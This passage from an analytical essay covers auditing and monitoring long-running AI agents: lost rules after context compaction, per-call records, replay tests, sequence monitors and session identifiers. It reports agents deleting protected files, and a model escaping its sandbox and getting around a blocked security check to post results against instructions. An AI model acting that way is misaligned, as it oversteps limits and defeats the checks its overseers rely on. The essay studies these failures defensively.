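| Blame | Whoever relied on the model to obey text | Whoever let the rule depend on a summary |
| Remedy | Change the model or how the context presents the rule | Keep the rule out of the summary's reach |

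Even for agent M, the missing rule is only a possible cause, because the model might have deleted the table anyway. Salle and colleagues suggest that a violation may also cause the omission, since an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it in its summary. An investigator can measure the rule's effect by rerunning agent M's last call many times with and without the rule in context. If the agent deletes the table in 40 of 100 runs without the rule and 2 of 100 with it, the missing rule accounts for about 38 of every 40 deletions.

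Both users stated the rule, so to them the agents are equally at fault. A company can't excuse the deletion by pointing to a summary its own product wrote. But only agent K's deletion is evidence that the model acts against rules it has received.

A developer who guesses the wrong cause may choose a fix that does nothing. Agent K already had the rule in its context, so pinning it there adds nothing. Training the model to obey rules in its context doesn't help agent M, because the rule is no longer there.

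Two agents can also have the same context but different logs. Suppose a third user never gave the rule, and that user's agent deletes a table from a context identical to agent M's. Agent M broke a rule and this agent didn't, but nobody could tell that from their contexts alone. Nor can anyone tell from the log alone whether a rule was visible to an agent, since agents K and M have the same log but only one of them could see the rule.

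An investigator can rebuild each context from a log of messages and tool results if the log also includes the summaries, every loaded file, the settings and the version of the harness. Such a log is enough for a safety analysis because it contains a record of every call in compressed form. A log of messages and tool results alone isn't enough, even when it is complete.

### A rule given in the first context and broken in the ninth

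Suppose a research lab asks an agent to reorganize its data and free up storage. The work takes nine contexts of about 900,000 tokens each, or about 8.1 million in total. In the first context, the user writes "don't delete anything in `raw`." In the ninth, the agent deletes 310 files from `raw`. The table shows what an investigator could learn from each record.

| Record | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
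| Exact context of the deleting call | What did the model receive? | A request to free two terabytes and a stored note that "the lab's data is backed up nightly", but no rule about `raw` |
| Compaction record | When did the rule disappear? | The third summary weakened it to "be careful with `raw`", and the sixth left it out |
| Session log | What did the user ask for, and what did the agent do? | The user gave the rule once and never withdrew it, and the agent deleted 310 files |
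| History of stored notes | Where did the note come from? | It originally covered only the folder `processed`, but a later update dropped the folder's name |
| Linked sessions | What happened elsewhere? | One session had checked the backups of `processed` only, and another had deleted 40 files from `raw` a week earlier |

An investigator who had only the session log would conclude that the agent ignored a clear instruction. An investigator who had only the last context would find the deletion reasonable, because the user wanted space and the note listed the data as backed up. Someone with both records would see that the rule had been lost, but not that the note was wrong or that 40 files were already gone.

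There are now two possible causes, the missing rule and the false note. No stored record can settle what the agent would have done without them, so the investigator has to rerun the deleting call. Suppose 50 runs of each version give these results:

| | False note | Corrected note |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule missing** | 30 deletions | 8 deletions |
| **Rule restored** | 1 deletion | 0 deletions |

Restoring the rule prevents almost all the deletions, and correcting the note prevents most of them. The lab should fix both, because the same note could mislead an agent whose user never gave a rule.

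If an agent deletes files, asking the model why it did so cannot replace rerunning the call that led to the deletion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replay, which repeats a decision with the same recorded inputs, from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards. The model would answer in a new call, based on the text in that call, and its weights store no record of the deletion.

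A ten-million-token window would hold this entire session. If the harness copied everything into it, there would be no compactions to investigate, and the log and the last context would be nearly the same. Short sessions already have this advantage. But the false note and the 40 deleted files came from other sessions, and a larger window wouldn't add those sessions to the record. As earlier experiments found, the model might also overlook a rule that was still in its context, so the investigator would still need to confirm what the harness had sent.

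### What to record for each call

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list five questions for an audit: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also prove that whether an agent followed a policy is undecidable if the decision requires a field that no relevant log entry has, however many events the log contains. For agents K and M, the missing field is the text that the harness sent to the model.

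In another of the paper's examples, a log shows that an agent queried customer records and then sent an email, but not that a policy check blocked the first version and a person approved the second. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell a properly approved email from an attempt to get around the check.

A useful record of a call would therefore include:

- the time, the session, the individual agent and any parent agent;
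- the text sent to the model, in order, with the source of each part;
- the model version and settings, and any state the server kept from earlier calls;
- the reply, and whether the harness ran, changed or blocked each tool request;
- the approval that permitted each action, and how many times the agent had already used it.

The number of times an approval is used matters because an agent that retries after a crash can carry out the approved action twice. Shah and Kathrotia also want a record whenever the harness compacts the context, writes to memory, restores an earlier state or passes work to a subagent.

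Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 runs and inserted a fault into 120 of them. The table shows how often an analysis of the records found the exact step where the fault began.

| Records available | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Standard OpenTelemetry trace | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records | 98.3% |
| Full records without links between pieces of text | 48.3% |
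| Full records without approvals and server state | 65.0% |
| Full records without the changes made by rewriting | 83.3% |

The 98.3% is weak evidence about real incidents, because the researchers chose faults that their records were designed to capture. The lower rows are more informative because they show that when a record leaves out one kind of information, an analysis can't always recover it from the rest.

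The harness can keep full records in little space by saving each piece of text once and, for each call, saving only references to the pieces it used. This works because most contexts repeat the previous one and add a little. If each call adds 4,000 tokens, the nine-context session has about 2,025 calls with an average context of 450,000 tokens. Saving every context in full would take about 911 million tokens, or 3.6 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Saving each piece of text once would take about 32 megabytes. Shah and Kathrotia's records, which hold references and fingerprints instead of full text, average 524 bytes, so 2,025 of them would add about 1 megabyte.

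Recording also adds little delay. Creating a record took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on its type. Some agents need more storage, especially those that work from screenshots, which can take up gigabytes per thousand steps. Checking whether a summary kept a rule also takes more compute, because it usually requires another model call.

### What tests in one context can show

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a fraction *a* of its opportunities when the rule is visible and a fraction *b* when it is missing. If the rule is visible at a fraction *v* of those opportunities, the overall rate is

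P(break) = *va* + (1 − *v*)*b*

With *a* = 1%, *b* = 30% and *v* = 35%, the agent breaks the rule at about 20% of its opportunities, but a test with the rule in view would measure a rate of 1%.

A test that fits in one context can measure *a*, and it can estimate *b* by leaving the rule out. The estimate of *b* may be off, because losing a rule can affect an agent differently from never having had it, as in Chen's experiments. The test can't measure *v*, because the harness never has to summarize. It also can't show whether a summary would include an approval that was never given, or whether a stored note would mislead a later session.

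A long task may fit in a single context. Salle and colleagues gave agents 6 to 10 hours per task but expected models with million-token windows to compact rarely at thresholds above 380,000 tokens. A developer who runs the same benchmarks with a harness's usual threshold would mostly be testing single contexts, so test reports should include the number of compactions.

A safety analysis should also name the harness, because another harness might keep the rule word for word. Salle and colleagues suggest tests in which users change their instructions over time, so that the agent can't recover the rules from its files. Xie and colleagues tested what carries over between sessions by comparing the stored state before and after the first session, tracing what the later session retrieved, and checking what the agent then did. This let them locate the step at which each attack failed.

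Three hundred multi-context test runs as long as the lab's session would generate 2.4 billion tokens of history and could still miss a violation rate of about 1%. Testers can generate fewer tokens by saving the context just after a compaction in a few long runs and starting many short tests from each saved context. This gives a good estimate of what the agent does with those summaries. But a few runs don't show how much summaries vary, so the method needs saved contexts from many runs.

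### Monitoring sequences of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. During an internal test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results to GitHub.

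OpenAI doesn't report whether the Slack instruction was still in the context when the model posted the results. If it was, the model followed one visible instruction over another. If it wasn't, the model may have had only the benchmark's instruction to follow. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, but the models could have overlooked instructions that were still in the context, or the instructions could have no longer been there.

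A series of actions can cause harm even if each one looks harmless, so approving them one at a time isn't enough. In another of OpenAI's cases, a security check blocked the model, which then got around it through steps that could each seem acceptable. The company paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

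OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The company had also seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and replayed runs don't always take the same path as the originals. OpenAI had also retrained the model to remember instructions better, so the monitor may not be the only reason for the improvement.

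A monitor should have access to the session log as well as the agent's current context, because the rule may have disappeared from the context. In the lab's case, a monitor that read only the context would not see the rule. It would find a request to free space, a note about backups and a deletion consistent with both. The current context is still useful for choosing a response. If the rule is missing from it, the harness can restore the rule and let the agent continue, but an agent that acts against a rule still in its context may need to stop.

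A monitor that is a language model also has a limited window. The lab's session is about eight times as long as a million-token window, so the monitor has to read it in parts. If it reads each part separately, it can miss that an action in the last part violates a rule stated in the first. It could instead read every pair of parts together. With 18 parts of 450,000 tokens there are 153 pairs, so the monitor would read about 138 million tokens, or 17 times the length of the session. It could still miss a harm that is apparent only from three parts together.

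Summarizing the parts takes less compute, but the monitor's summaries can lose rules just as the agent's can. A better approach is to give the monitor a verbatim list of the user's rules and approvals with every part. Ordinary code can track running totals, such as the amount spent. The list won't help with a harm that no rule describes, so the monitor also needs a way to search earlier events.

Organizing the evidence also helps. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, gave monitors a structured graph of the evidence from software tasks. Across eight models, the graph helped monitors identify important decisions and find the relevant evidence in most settings, compared with reading the original context. It didn't help in every setting, so people still need to be able to check the original text.

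### Linking one session to another

Even a perfect monitor of one session can't detect a harm spread over several, because it needs identifiers to find the other sessions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each "instance" of an AI system an identifier and attaching information such as previous incidents and links to related instances. A saved conversation keeps its identifier when a user reloads it, but if the user branches it, each branch gets a new identifier linked to the original.

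They define an instance loosely as a context window and an initial user, which roughly matches a chat session. Taken literally, this would divide the lab's session into nine instances. Their appendix instead defines an instance by its history of interaction, which would keep the nine contexts together. That definition is more useful here because the rule in the first context determines whether the deletion in the ninth was a violation.

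Links between instances can help investigators find out who is responsible. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, an agent starts several subagents, possibly through different companies, to make scam phone calls. Each subagent's identifier links back to the original agent, so investigators can follow the links to the person who started that agent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that investigators could also trace internet addresses, though more slowly, and that a scammer could choose companies that don't issue identifiers.

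Sometimes the logs already exist, but nothing links them to the decision being examined. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that used an agent in customer identity checks. The institution logged the agent's tool calls without the applicant's case number, so auditors who started from a rejected application couldn't reliably find the document searches and policy checks behind the decision. The institution then required every tool call to include the case number, and its auditors could reconstruct the calls for any case.

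A case number groups sessions by the decision they contributed to, while a user identifier groups them by account. One account may run many unrelated agents, and one person may have several accounts, so a user identifier can be too broad or too narrow. An agent's name is often too vague. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that "coder" can refer to different model versions, sessions or sets of permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own lasting identifier, even when agents are otherwise identical. Investigators can't rely on behavior to tell agents apart, because the same prompt can lead to different actions, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains.

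Identifiers don't capture every connection between sessions. A user can copy an old conversation into a new session, which leaves no link between the two. The agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated through a shared package service, so a search by parent agent might not have connected them. Investigators also need to link sessions by what agents wrote to and read from shared places. Lin and colleagues' Scroll makes part of this easier by keeping events from all of an agent's sessions in one log, labeled by session and agent.

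An attacker could also steal an identifier and use it to make an innocent user look responsible, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating identifiers as conclusive evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

### Privacy

Linking a user's sessions can reveal more about them than any single session. A user might mention an illness in one session and an employer in another, and someone who linked the two could work out who is ill. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of activity can identify people, that governments could force companies to name users, and that companies could use linked histories to rank customers. They recommend only limited experiments with identifiers, mainly for agents that make financial transactions or contact people.

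*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which a service can verify that an agent belongs to a real person or organization without learning which one. According to Shah and Kathrotia, tracing the owner requires separate legal demands to two agencies. However, each service can still link all the identified calls that an agent makes to it, and enough linked calls might reveal the owner.

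The harness can also limit what its records of context reveal by storing a keyed hash of each piece of text, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. An investigator who has the key and the exact words of a rule can check whether the rule was in a context without reading the rest. This doesn't work if a summary paraphrased the rule, because different words produce a different fingerprint. The investigator then needs the text itself, which Shah and Kathrotia would keep in an encrypted store or one with restricted access.

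Keeping the full text for a limited time reduces the risk, but a stored memory can outlast the text it came from. If part of a conversation produced one, Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep that part for as long as it keeps the memory. Otherwise, an agent could act on the note about backups after the evidence of the note's original scope had been deleted. If a user wants to delete the conversation, it is safer to delete the notes that came from it too.

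An organization can keep references and fingerprints for every call, delete most of the full text after a few weeks, and require a specific reason before anyone links sessions. Some investigations will then fail for lack of evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that records distinguish evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured. For example, if the lab had deleted its old summaries for privacy, an investigator should be able to see that they once existed, and not assume that the harness never compacted the session.
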